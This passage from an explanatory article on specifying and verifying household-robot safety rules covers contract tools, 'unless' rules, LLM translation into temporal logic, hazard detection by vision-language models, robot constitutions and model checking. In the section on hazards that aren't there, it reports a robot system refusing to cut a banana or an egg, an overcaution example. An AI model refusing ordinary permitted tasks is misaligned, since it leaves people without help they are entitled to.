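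CROME next groups goals into the same scenario if their contexts can be true together, and separates them otherwise. L contexts can produce up to 2^L − 1 combinations, but the software drops those that contradict known facts, such as day and night at once. CROME checks the contracts for conflicts and tries to build a controller that keeps the guarantees whenever the surroundings satisfy the assumptions.

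The researchers tried this on a robot's mission in an urgent-care clinic. The robot had to patrol, hand out medicine, welcome patients and recharge. It patrolled the corridor at night, and the entrance and pharmacy by day. It took patients with mild symptoms to the waiting room and those with severe symptoms to isolation. CROME found five scenarios in this mission. The program ran out of memory when building one controller for the whole mission, but it built a separate controller for each scenario, taking between 25 seconds and 16 minutes.

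Splitting the rules by context may therefore make a home robot's specification manageable too. But if a toddler walks in while the robot is carrying an open mug under the "no child" controller, the "child present" controller takes over in a state that already breaks the lid rule. The clinic example shows that a controller can be built for each scenario, but not what the robot should do when the scenario changes.

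### Rules with "unless"

Few carers, lawyers or relatives can read temporal logic, but they can usually say when a rule shouldn't apply. The SLEEC rule language lets them write such exceptions directly. The name stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe the language and its tools. A rule for the tea might be:

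when TeaReady then HandOver within 5 minutes, unless tremor then PlaceOnTable, unless childPresent then KeepInKitchen.

If more than one exception is true, the last one listed applies. When the resident has a tremor and a child is present, the tea stays in the kitchen. If an engineer swapped the order of the two exceptions, the robot would put the tea on the table next to the child.

"Unless" in a safety rule can't be replaced with an ordinary logical "or". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a care robot that should open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, when it should keep them closed and explain why. A further exception tells it to open them if the user is highly distressed. Some earlier work read "unless" as "or", but "the robot opens the curtains or the user is undressed" is also true if the robot opens them while the user is undressed. With the further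 exception, the "or"s can also be combined in two ways that are not equivalent. The paper avoids these problems by giving the conditions and responses a fixed order. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) had already given such rules a precise logical form that standard solvers can process.

Rules from several people may conflict. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, a wheeled robot helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. After a smoke alarm, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds the person on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person doesn't agree, in which case it must not call during that time.

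A tool called SLEEC-TK compares rules two at a time. It translates them into a model of timed events and checks for a *conflict*, meaning that no robot could always obey both, or a *redundancy*, meaning that obeying one always involves obeying the other. It finds a conflict between the fire rule and the fall rule. If the person falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the fire rule requires a call by the third minute after the fall, but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth.

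Calinescu and colleagues resolve this by cutting the ban to one minute. This also shortens the ban when there is no fire, so a person who has fallen and wants to be left alone gets only one minute of protection. An exception for smoke would have kept the longer ban in that case.

Redundant rules do less damage, but they can mislead people. If one rule requires a lid near any child and another requires one near children under three, a parent who relaxes only the second rule will find that the robot still requires a lid.

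Another tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, examines all the rules together. Users also tell it which harms the rules must prevent and what the robot must still be able to do. In the fall example, it found that the robot could never call for help for an unresponsive person, because someone who is unconscious can't agree to the call. The repaired rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and doesn't agree. The robot therefore needs a new ability to find out whether the person responds, for instance by asking "Are you okay?"

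It helps to check the whole set of rules together, because a tool that compares them only in pairs can miss a conflict. In the tea delivery, suppose the robot must not hand a mug to a resident with a tremor, must not use the low table while a child is present, and must deliver the tea within five minutes. If handing over the mug and placing it on the low table are the only ways to deliver the tea, the robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

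Consent can also change during a task. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses LEGOS-SLEEC to analyze a system that tracks a patient's vital signs outdoors. A new consent profile made the tracking impermissible after it had started, but stopping would have defeated the monitoring goal, so the controller had no permitted way to continue.

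The rules also leave some safety work to other software. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives nine SLEEC rules for a humanoid that supports people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre, but leaves severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary mission software. These worked examples show that the tools can find serious mistakes in small rule sets, but LEGOS-SLEEC can check only for harms that somebody has listed, so the examples are not evidence that a household's rules will be complete.

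### From a sentence to a formula

The resident is unlikely to write G((hot ∧ child) → lid) herself, but a language model can try to write it for her. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from software documents, had each model translate every requirement five times, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

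The models' accuracy depended on more than sentence length. All 30 translations were correct for a fairly complicated rule about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens, because the rule's wording maps directly onto "if" and "until". But only five of 30 were correct for a short rule that allows a manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong formula permitted the override when neither condition was true but did not forbid it when either was.

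The same mistake is easy to make with the tea. "You may hand her the mug, except when a child is present" could become

G(¬child → may_hand_over).

This formula places no restriction on the robot when a child is present. The necessary prohibition is G(child → ¬hand_over). In another difficult sentence, only the person who started a call could talk, and everyone else could only listen. The models often left out one group, and only eight of 30 translations were correct. A household rule such as "only the carer may change the temperature limit" has a similar structure.

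*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) reports much lower accuracy for a model trained on requirements from 13 fields, including robotics and home automation. The system first produces fixed English phrases, such as "always, if p, then q", and then converts them mechanically into LTL. On new requirements, 93.7% of its formulas were well formed, but only 27.8% were logically equivalent to the reference formula.

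The tests are not directly comparable. Newcomb and Ochoa treated their own formulas as guides and judged whether each translation matched the meaning of the requirement. Quansah and Bonnah required exact equivalence to one reference, and some of their formulas were deeply nested. *LTLGuard* (2026), which describes a system that helps small language models with this task, points out that such strict scoring can reject plausible readings of an ambiguous sentence. Even so, a high rate of well-formed output doesn't show that the rules are accurate.

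Quansah and Bonnah's software also rejects formulas that no trace can satisfy and those that every trace satisfies. Together with the syntax check, this catches 28.4% of the errors. The other 71.6% pass. In a sample of 100 such errors, 41 came from putting part of the formula in the wrong place and 28 from confusing similar operators, most often "until" with "weak until". The spill rule, for example, could become

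(spill → ¬cross) W dry.

This formula is well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, so it would pass all the checks. But it stops applying the first time the robot finds the floor dry. If that happens at breakfast, the formula no longer covers a spill at lunch.

A formula with the right logical structure must also refer to the right things. In a home, "the little one" might mean the grandchild, the dog or the smaller mug. English and colleagues tested translation systems in three simulated settings (a warehouse, traffic lights and a search-and-rescue mission). When placeholders such as "prop_1" replaced the names of actions and objects, the best system translated every sentence correctly. When a system also had to find those phrases and link them to the simulated world, the best accuracy fell to between 46% and 60%. For instance, it had to recognise that "glass for alcoholic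 beverage" meant the object called *wine_glass*. The language models in this test were small and are now old, so newer ones may do better.

The resident can check a rule without learning the notation. English and colleagues supply one trace that satisfies each formula and one that breaks it. A robot could turn such traces into short stories: "The floor was dry at eight. Tea spilled at noon, and I drove through it. Is that allowed?" If the resident says no but the formula allows it, somebody has to correct the formula. Newcomb and Ochoa also recommend plain-language explanations and timelines, but a language model may explain the sentence it was given to translate instead of the formula it wrote, so stories derived from the formula are a better check.

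### Who may change a rule

Even a correct formula doesn't settle whose wishes it should represent. The resident may want hot tea while her carer wants it lukewarm. Her daughter, who bought the robot and lives elsewhere, may have forbidden it to use the good cups, and a guest may ask for an open mug while the toddler is in the room. Tsai and colleagues discuss a homeowner and a guest, but not a resident who disagrees with her carer. One possible division of authority follows who bears the risk:

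| Person | May add a restriction | May relax a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | On anything the robot does for her or in her rooms | If it protects only her |
| Carer | Within the care that the resident has agreed to | If the resident, or whoever may legally decide for her, has given permission |
| Owner who lives elsewhere | On the use of the owner's property | If it protects only that property |
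| Guest | For the guest's own protection, or a child's, until they leave | If it protects only the guest |

In this scheme, nobody in the household may relax the maker's basic limits, such as the maximum force of the arm. The carer can't veto hot tea for a resident who is alone and can weigh the risk. While the toddler is there, the resident can't waive the lid rule. The right to add restrictions also needs limits, because if a guest could ban hot drinks permanently, the resident might have to make her own tea after the guest had left.

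*Overriding* a rule also differs from *releasing* it. Releasing the spill rule requires evidence that the floor is dry, and nobody's permission can dry a floor. Somebody who tells the robot to drive through the puddle is overriding the rule and needs the authority to do so. Tsai and colleagues would let either verified physical evidence or an authorised person lift a restriction, so the spill rule becomes

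G(spill → (¬cross W (dry ∨ authorised))).

A guest who says "I've wiped it up" gives the robot a reason to inspect the floor, but does not thereby release the rule.

Most vision-language-action models have no separate input for safety rules, so a rule has to go in the same instruction as the task, such as making tea. Tsai and colleagues argue that putting the rule at the front of the prompt is not enough, because its position does not guarantee that it will control the robot's actions. They propose two inputs. The *protection* input contains the physical outcome to preserve, who established it and how far it may be changed. The *task* input contains what the current user wants. If the homeowner has barred the robot from a room and a guest asks it to fetch something from there, the robot treats the request as a proposed task and leaves the rule unchanged.

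The separation should also allow narrow exceptions, so that permission to enter one room doesn't loosen the rules for the others. A warning label or the model's own inference may alert the robot to a hazard, but neither should be able to change a rule. Tsai and colleagues suggest using separate encoders for the two inputs, or markers that distinguish them inside the model, together with an outside check on who may change the protection. Researchers have trained language models to prioritize some instructions over others, and the CaMeL system separates trusted commands from untrusted data in software agents, but neither approach yet establishes who may command a robot's physical actions.

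Tsai and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unknown whether a model would keep the two inputs separate after further training, over a long conversation, or when it turns them into movements. The robot must also recognise who is speaking, or it could give a guest the resident's authority. A simple first test could use cold water and a doll in place of the toddler. A guest would ask for an open mug 20 times in one afternoon, in different words, and the researchers would count how often the robot brought it.

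## Can a robot work out the right constraints from what it sees?

Every rule in the previous section depended on a person thinking of the hazard first. But nobody can list in advance every hazard in every home, such as a tricycle in the hall or a tea towel on the toaster. Designers therefore want robots to work out some of the rules for themselves. A vision-language model is a natural candidate because its training data contain a great deal about how people get hurt. The data don't cover the particular resident's living room, but they probably include many warnings about toddlers and hot drinks.

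Usually, a model identifies the objects that matter (such as a mug, a toddler and a low table), infers what could go wrong (the toddler may pull the mug over) and generates a constraint (no hot drinks on that table while the toddler is present). Other software then finds the table in the robot's 3D map.

Any of these steps can fail. The model might fail to detect the toddler behind the armchair, or detect her but account only for the risk of a collision. Even if it generates the right rule, the software may get the table's position wrong by half a metre.

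The procedure can produce different limits for the same movement. In experiments that Tsai and colleagues describe, a safety filter restricted a robot arm differently when it held a cup of water than when it held a dry sponge. The filter also stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave.

### From an image to a no-go area

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system for mobile robots without a map of their surroundings. The robot starts with only a general guideline, such as "follow pedestrian social norms". As it drives, a vision-language model writes specific rules from the camera images.

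The prompt lists five kinds of thing for the model to look for: solid obstacles, signs of danger, people or objects that need personal space, objects arranged as a barrier, and surfaces meant for travel. Wet-floor signs and forklifts are not in the prompt, so the model has to recognise that they signal danger. The model writes a short justification, then lists safe and unsafe regions, describing each with one of four operators and a type of object.

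| Operator | Part of the image it selects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ON | A surface | ON(floor) is safe to drive on |
| NEAR | The object itself | NEAR(table) is unsafe because the robot would hit it |
| AROUND | The object and a border around it | AROUND(wet_floor_sign) is unsafe because the floor nearby may be slippery |
| BETWEEN | Everything inside a rubber band stretched around all the objects of one type | BETWEEN(cone) is unsafe if a row of cones closes off an area |

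A segmentation model, SAM 3, outlines each named object in the image. CORE then computes

safe pixels = (all pixels in safe regions) − (all pixels in unsafe regions).

So an object the model fails to name still doesn't count as safe floor, provided its pixels don't belong to the floor. But the object doesn't get any border that AROUND would have added.

Next, CORE uses depth readings to project the pixels onto a floor map with cells 20 centimetres wide. For each cell, it counts how many projected points were safe and how many were unsafe, and estimates

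P(safe) = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe).

The robot may enter a cell if this value is at least 0.5. A control barrier function then changes the robot's commands as little as possible while limiting how quickly the robot may approach the edge of the safe area.

Two of these choices would cause trouble in the tea delivery. First, the 0.5 threshold treats both kinds of error alike. A cell with 60 safe points and 40 unsafe ones counts as safe, although driving through a puddle is much worse than taking a detour. Second, the formula gives old points the same weight as new ones. If a patch of floor has collected 2,000 safe points during the morning, the robot won't avoid a new spill there until the patch has also collected more than 2,000 unsafe points.

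Second, CORE uses a model to identify that the child needs a buffer, but a fixed setting determines the width of the AROUND border in pixels. A 50-pixel kernel adds roughly 25 pixels on each side. With the camera in the hardware trials, that is about 14 centimetres to the side of an object three metres away and 32 centimetres at seven metres. Neither figure is based on a toddler's reach or speed, which the earlier calculation used to derive a distance of 2.3 metres.

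### A guarantee that depends on looking ahead

CORE's safety filter can keep the robot inside the safe area only if the robot starts there and the map doesn't change suddenly. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore assume that perception finds each hazard before the robot enters it. They then ask how often this assumption will fail.

Let r be the distance to the nearest hazard that the robot has not detected. They give each situation a score,

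c / (r + ℓ),

where c and ℓ are positive constants. The score rises as an undetected hazard gets nearer and reaches c/ℓ when the robot drives into it. Each new image gives the robot another chance to notice the hazard, which lowers the expected score. If the robot looks often enough to keep the expected score at or below c(δ − γ)/ℓ, then

P(the robot ever enters an unsafe area) ≤ δ.

γ is a share of the risk reserved for contexts that the model may never interpret correctly, however many observations it receives. The proof uses Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a non-negative quantity will ever rise far above its starting value if its expected value doesn't increase. For example, with c = 1, ℓ = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0, entering a hazard corresponds to a score of 10. If the expected score stays at or below 1, the score has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10.

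The paper bases its claim that the robot will complete at least 90% of its journeys safely on an estimate of how often the robot misses a hazard. On 100 test images, the model identified unsafe regions correctly 85% of the time, but the researchers used a more cautious 75%. The robot travels at 0.35 metres per second and makes a new judgement about every three seconds, so it makes three judgements over four metres. If the judgements are independent, the probability that it misses a hazard all three times is 0.25³, or 1.6%.

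However, a model that doesn't recognise a hazard in one image may well miss it in the next. If the 25% of failures all come from contexts that the model never understands, extra images don't help, and the guarantee falls to 75%, a figure that Ravichandran and colleagues give in their appendix. They say in the main text that they set aside a third of the permitted risk for such contexts, but they set aside none when they calculate the 90% figure in the appendix.

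The time between looks is also optimistic. The appendix reports averages of 4.4 seconds for the model's reasoning and 0.75 seconds for finding the regions. At that rate, the robot would get only about two looks in four metres, and a running toddler could cross a living room between them.

CORE also discards measurements from within three metres of the robot, because nearby objects block the camera's view of the wider scene, and from beyond seven metres, because the depth estimates become unreliable. If a toddler steps out from behind a sofa two metres away, CORE's map won't include her unless the robot detected her earlier. Many living rooms are hardly larger than the near zone that CORE ignores, and the robot would need a separate system to cover it.

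### Trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a laboratory

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE on 12 tasks, each repeated five times, in a simulated warehouse, hospital and outdoor residential area. In half the tasks, the ordinary controller directed the robot somewhere unsafe, such as through a row of cones, close to a working forklift or past a wet-floor sign. The other tasks were safe, and the robot had to complete them without unnecessary interference.

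| Method | Source of its rules | Safe runs completed | Unsafe runs prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Correct rules supplied in advance | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| CORE | Model that sees the scene | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| No context | Language model that writes rules before seeing the scene | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Geometric | Obstacle avoidance only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The robot did better with CORE, which lets it see the scene before it writes the rules, than with the "no context" version. Rules written beforehand, such as "avoid hazard indicators", were too general and worked only when a hazard had obvious signs.

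Two of CORE's three failures occurred because the model produced the right constraint too late. In one hospital run, it identified a table and a rubbish bin but missed a wet-floor sign visible in the image, and its justification was that there were no hazards. It found the sign in the other four runs of the same task. Noise in the depth readings caused the third failure by putting a nonexistent obstacle on the map.

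The researchers also ran 30 trials with Spot, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory. CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 safe runs and 13 of 15 unsafe ones. In one of the four failures, the model wrote an overly strict rule. In the others, CORE put a constraint in the wrong place or misidentified an object. The safety filter caused no failures in either set of trials, so improving it would have helped little.

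Preventing 28 of 30 unsafe runs is consistent with the 90% guarantee but doesn't establish it. Even if all the runs were independent, a system with a true prevention rate of 85% would do at least that well about 15% of the time. These runs may not be independent, because they repeated only six unsafe tasks.

The results also depended heavily on the model and prompt. The model in the trials, Gemma 3 27B, identified 91% of safe regions and 85% of unsafe ones in the 100 test images. A version with 12 billion parameters took about half as long but found only 67% of the unsafe regions. Qwen3-VL 30B took 26.6 seconds per image and found 73% of the unsafe regions. When the researchers removed the instructions on how to choose an operator, Gemma 3 27B found 80% of unsafe regions instead of 85%. Without the written justification, it found 77% of unsafe regions and 61% of safe ones, down from 91%.

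These trials are weaker evidence about homes. Cones and wet-floor signs warn strangers, and people don't usually put a sign beside a puddle in their own kitchen. CORE also decides where a robot may drive, whereas the tea robot has to decide where it may leave a mug. CORE's operators could mark the low table as an obstacle, but they can't express "no hot drinks here until the toddler goes home".

### When the instruction creates the danger

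A request for tea is harmless in itself but can be dangerous in a room with a low table and a toddler. In *HomeGuard*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to find such combinations of request and scene. One of their examples is "heat food in the microwave", which is safe with a ceramic bowl but dangerous with a metal one.

HomeGuard takes one image and one instruction. It first checks whether the instruction is openly destructive, such as "shatter the window". If it isn't, HomeGuard draws a box around each object the robot will handle and notes its material, temperature or position. It then draws boxes around other objects that could make the task unsafe. Finally, it decides whether there is a hazard and names the safety principle involved. For "put the tea on the low table", the first set of boxes should contain the mug and the table, and the second should contain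 the toddler.

Lu and colleagues made HomeGuard's training data from photographs of real rooms. For each photograph, a model generated an ordinary instruction and planned two edits, one that made the instruction dangerous to follow and one that kept it safe. An image editor then made the edits. For an instruction that involves a microwave, it might add a metal bowl to one copy and a ceramic bowl to the other. Because the instruction is the same for both copies, HomeGuard can't learn to raise an alarm whenever the word "microwave" appears. After automatic filtering, the dataset contained 10,257 unsafe scenes and 5,710 safe ones.

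HomeGuard first learned to imitate worked examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct verdicts and explanations, and boxes that overlapped the right objects. Lu and colleagues tested it on 512 unsafe and 272 safe scenes that people had checked.

| Model | Unsafe scenes flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Safe scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HomeGuard-8B | 91.0% | 74.9% | 13.1% |
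| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5% | 61.0% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.0% | 39.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the untrained base model | 67.6% | 33.2% | 32.6% |

The right-hand columns matter as much as the detection rate. In about 16% of the unsafe scenes, HomeGuard raised an alarm but gave a reason that didn't match the labelled hazard. If the robot identifies the hazard as a scratched table when the danger is to the toddler, it may add a coaster and leave the mug there.

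The rewards for drawing the boxes mainly reduced false alarms. Without them, the smaller HomeGuard-4B still flagged 91% of the unsafe scenes, but it also flagged 42% of the safe ones, compared with 22% for the full version. A model can get a high detection rate by flagging everything, so a detection rate reported without a false alarm rate is little evidence that the model can tell unsafe scenes from safe ones.

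Even with a false-alarm rate of 13%, the resident would soon learn to ignore HomeGuard's warnings. If one in 100 of her requests were risky and HomeGuard's test results carried over to her home, it would give about nine correct warnings and 130 false ones in 1,000 requests. The rate was higher on two benchmarks made by other researchers, where HomeGuard-8B flagged 25% and 31% of the safe cases.

HomeGuard helped a planner when it supplied both the hazard and its location. On IS-Bench, a simulated test of household tasks, overall task success rose from 61.4% to 73.9%, and the share of tasks completed safely rose from 29.5% to 45.7%, which is still less than half. In a demonstration where a laptop was in the way of a pouring task, the planner planned to move the laptop and then pour, instead of refusing the task.

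HomeGuard assesses a single 2D image, so it can't detect that the toddler is walking towards the table. The researchers leave moving people to future work. HomeGuard has also not run on a physical robot.

### Robot constitutions

CORE and HomeGuard produce rules for the scene in front of the robot. A *robot constitution*, by contrast, is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers put in a model's prompt before it judges any scene. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind generated such lists automatically and built a test called ASIMOV to compare them.

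The researchers began with frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. They used a vision-language model to generate a change that would make a scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator to make the change. They then used the vision-language model to generate several contexts for the new image, instructions for each context, and rules that would prevent the bad outcomes, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

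Thousands of rules produced in this way overlap or conflict. One method builds the constitution one rule at a time, adding a rule only if the list doesn't already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict. Another process amends the rules. A language model invents a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, rewrites the rule to handle it, and repeats this until it finds no more problems. For example, Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human would forbid life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

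This amendment shows how the process can make a rule harder to check. "Do not cut a person" is crude, but a machine can check it fairly easily. "Minimise harm" allows the surgery but is no longer a safety constraint in the sense used here, because somebody still has to decide what counts as harm and how to measure it. Sermanet and colleagues found that rules tended to become general and wordy after ten rounds of amendment.

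A language model turned injury reports into test questions about situations with safer and more dangerous actions. The reports come from emergency departments at about 100 American hospitals, which recorded 338,265 cases in 2023. The robot constitutions came from the images, not the reports.

To measure agreement with people, Sermanet and colleagues compared a model's yes-or-no answers with human labels. Without a constitution, the question was whether an instruction was undesirable. With one, it was whether the instruction broke the rules. They also ran an "adversary" version in which the prompt told the model to reverse its sense of good and bad but still obey any constitution. This separates what the written rules contribute from what the model already knows. The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro include:

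| Constitution | Agreement, normal | Agreement, adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws after ten amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 128 generated rules after ten amendments | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline result of 84.3% is the average of the two figures in the last row. In normal use, the constitution in that row did only about four percentage points better than no constitution, and part of that gap may come from the different question. The generated rules helped much more when the model's own judgement was unreliable. Amending the constitutions improved some and made others worse, including Asimov's.

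The best constitution is also about 298,000 characters long, the length of a short novel. Few residents would read it, so they couldn't easily find a rule that was wrong for their home. Sermanet and colleagues chose it from 339 constitutions using the same test questions they scored it on, so its score is probably slightly too high.

Google DeepMind has since extended the test. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, the second version tests whether models judge injury risks, obey limits for a particular robot body and notice danger developing in a video. *ARC* reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and other leading models of the time all broke at least 30% of the constraints when they had to combine the robot's limits, physics and images. The models were given the limits, so supplying the right rule doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. *ASIMOV Benchmark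 v2* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that write out their safety reasoning do better on constraints.

The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 with the Gemini Robotics 2 models. It tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) claim significant gains for their model at following safety instructions and detecting people. They also say it stopped a humanoid when somebody came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. Google ran these tests on its own model, and stopping near people is only part of what the tea delivery requires.

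### The lamp cord

In the first section's example of a lamp cord looped around a pitcher's handle, the danger lies in a relation between ordinary objects: if the lamp moves, the pitcher moves too. With invented names for the conditions, the missing rule could be written as

G(linked(lamp, pitcher) → ¬move(lamp)).

None of CORE's four operators can express that two objects are linked. They describe areas on, near, around or between objects, and these areas can be the same whether the cord goes through the handle or behind it. HomeGuard looks for functional connections and might put a box around the pitcher, but its boxes could also be the same in both cases. A general rule such as "avoid breaking things" covers this case, but the robot can't apply it until it infers that pulling the lamp will pull the pitcher.

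Tsai and colleagues place the error in grounding if the robot doesn't notice the link, and in a later step if it notices the link and pulls anyway. That later step could be predicting the result, forming the constraint or enforcing it. A better safety filter would help only with enforcement.

If the camera can't show where the cord goes, Tsai and colleagues want the robot to look from another angle or ask the user. They also suggest testing the robot on two scenes with the same instruction and the lamp and pitcher in the same positions, where the only difference is whether the cord can pull the pitcher. A robot that refuses in both scenes has learned to avoid lamps near glass, and one that proceeds in both has missed the cord. The tea scenario needs a similar test, with a tablecloth that hangs within the toddler's reach in one scene and is tucked away in the other.

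### Hazards that aren't there

Models also report hazards that don't exist or apply a sensible rule too broadly. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues' system correctly objected to using a knife on a person's hand. In another test, it refused to let somebody cut a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. The researchers treat the egg answer as a moral judgement and not simply an error, because some people would agree with it.

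Such mistakes do more harm when a robot can only judge a task "safe" or "unsafe", because it has no intermediate response. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) also lets the models it tests accept a task with explicit constraints or ask a clarifying question. In tests that follow a task over time, they can also recover from a failure or call for help. If the tea robot wrongly suspects that a cushion is a toddler, it can fit a lid and look again, which delays the resident's tea by a few seconds, rather than refuse to bring it.

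### What the robot has to be told

Better vision won't solve every problem, because some of the facts that matter are not visible.

| Fact | What a camera may show | What else the robot may need |
|---|---|---|
| The tea is hot | Steam, sometimes | A thermometer or the time of pouring |
| The resident has a tremor | Shaking in a video, but little in a still image | Her own account or a test with an empty mug |
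| A toddler is coming this afternoon | Nothing | A message from the family |
| The resident is allergic to milk | Nothing | A record that she or her carer has confirmed |

An image of a woman with a cappuccino on her table doesn't show that she can drink milk, because the drink may contain oat milk or belong to someone else. A model could still infer a rule such as "ask about allergies before preparing food for a new person", which is useful because it makes the robot ask for the missing fact.

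People leave out things that a camera would show. A resident may tell the robot about her allergy but not about the puddle that formed five minutes ago. The oracle in the CORE trials did slightly better than the vision-language model, but its researchers knew exactly which hazards the scenes contained, and a resident giving instructions on the first day doesn't.

Facts about people and their wishes should therefore come from the people concerned and stay in force until an authorised person changes them. The model can add temporary restrictions for what it sees, such as a wet patch or a child in the room, and check regularly whether they still apply. It could also propose a lasting rule, such as "no hot drinks on the low table when your grandchild visits", and let the resident correct it. Sermanet and colleagues likewise want people to review generated rules and have the final say.

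Fixed limits should not depend on either source. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends enforcing protective stops, permissions, and hard limits on force and speed below the model, so that safety never rests on the model's judgement alone. The allergy rule should be enforced there too. Even if the model lists no hazards in the kitchen, the robot should still check the carton against the resident's record before it adds milk to her tea.

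## What can be proved before the robot acts?

Once the rules for the tea delivery are written as formulas, a program can look for ways to break them before the robot acts. The usual technique is *model checking*. An engineer describes the robot and its surroundings as a set of states with possible steps between them, and the program searches every state those steps can reach. If it finds a violation, it returns a *counterexample*, a sequence of steps ending in the violation. If it finishes the search without finding a violation, the rule holds for every possible sequence of steps in the model.

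### A tea delivery in six states

Suppose the robot checks that no child is in the living room, carries the tea in and puts it on the low table. A child can come in or leave at any step. The model records only the robot's stage and whether a child is in the room, so it has 3 × 2 = 6 states.

| State | Robot | Child | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About to check the room | Out | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | About to check the room | In | 1 or 2 |
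| 3 | Check passed, carrying the tea | Out | 5 or 6 |
| 4 | Check passed, carrying the tea | In | 5 or 6 |
| 5 | Hot tea on the low table | Out | 5 or 6 |
| 6 | Hot tea on the low table | In | 5 or 6 |

The rule G ¬(on_table ∧ child) means that hot tea is never on the low table while a child is in the room. Only state 6 breaks it, so the program checks whether any route leads there. The delivery can begin in state 1 or 2. From state 1 the program reaches 3 and 4, and from those it reaches 5 and 6. In one counterexample, 1 → 4 → 6, the room is empty when the robot checks, the toddler comes in while the robot is carrying the tea, and the robot puts the mug down beside her.

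No check beforehand can make the rule true as long as the robot uses the low table and the child is free to enter. If the robot looks again before it puts the mug down, so that state 4 leads back to state 1 or 2, the search then returns the path 1 → 3 → 6, in which the toddler comes in just as the robot sets down the mug. She can also come in later (the step from 5 to 6).

The robot could use a high counter instead. Or the engineer could assume that an adult keeps the child out from the check until the tea has cooled. This assumption removes states 4 and 6, and the rule holds in the other four. The proof is then correct, but it doesn't protect a child whose parents don't know about the assumption.

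A rule with "eventually" fails in another way. If the toddler never leaves the room, the model stays in state 2 forever and the tea never arrives. This is a counterexample to "the tea eventually arrives", although most parents would want the robot to wait.

### The robot house

Researchers at the universities of Liverpool and Hertfordshire applied model checking to a real domestic robot more than ten years ago. The Care-O-bot, made by the German institute Fraunhofer IPA, is a "robot butler" with one arm and a tray. It worked in Hertfordshire's Robot House, a three-bedroom suburban house with more than 50 sensors on things like doors, chairs and appliances. The robot followed 31 default rules stored in a database. Under one of them, it lowered its tray if the tray was raised and empty.

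Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, translated these rules into Brahms, a language for modelling how people and machines work together. Other software converted the result into input for a model checker called SPIN. The model covered an afternoon with one resident, who could watch television, go to the kitchen or living room, send the robot to either room, or do nothing. They proved four properties:

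- If the resident tells the robot to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If she tells it to go to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If somebody is on the sofa and the television is on, the robot eventually goes over and asks whether she would like to watch together.
- At 5 p.m., the robot eventually registers that her medicine is due.

SPIN searched about 650,000 to 750,000 states for each property, which took 20 to 31 seconds. None of the properties concerns an injury, and the medicine property is weaker than the requirement that the robot remind the resident. The formula is true as soon as the robot records that the medicine is due, even if it never tells her.

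The researchers had invented this resident's behaviour. In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2016), Webster, Dixon and colleagues extended the afternoon to 9 p.m. and then refined the model of the resident three times, using a sensor log of one person who had lived in the house for about four and a half days. The log's 569 entries recorded when activities such as preparing a hot drink began and ended.

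| Model of the resident | What she can do | States searched | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Six options each hour | 302,160 to 576,317 | 10 to 18 s |
| Replay of the log | Exactly what the log records | 45,272 to 114,501 | 3 to 8 s |
| Free choice | 26 separate activities | 1.1 to 1.3 million | 104 to 111 s |
| Free choice with overlaps | 133 combinations, such as sitting down, eating and taking medicine | 4.2 to 4.6 million | 848 to 872 s |

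The robot satisfied all four properties in every version. However, the full log produced more distinct names than SPIN accepts, so the replay covers only the first 21 hours. A replay is weak as a proof because it contains a single course of events. It is more useful for testing the model, which is wrong if the real robot behaved differently during those 21 hours.

All four versions assume that the sensors are always right and that only one person lives in the house. In Webster and colleagues' example, the resident also accepts every invitation to watch television with the robot.

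### What happens when the doorbell rings

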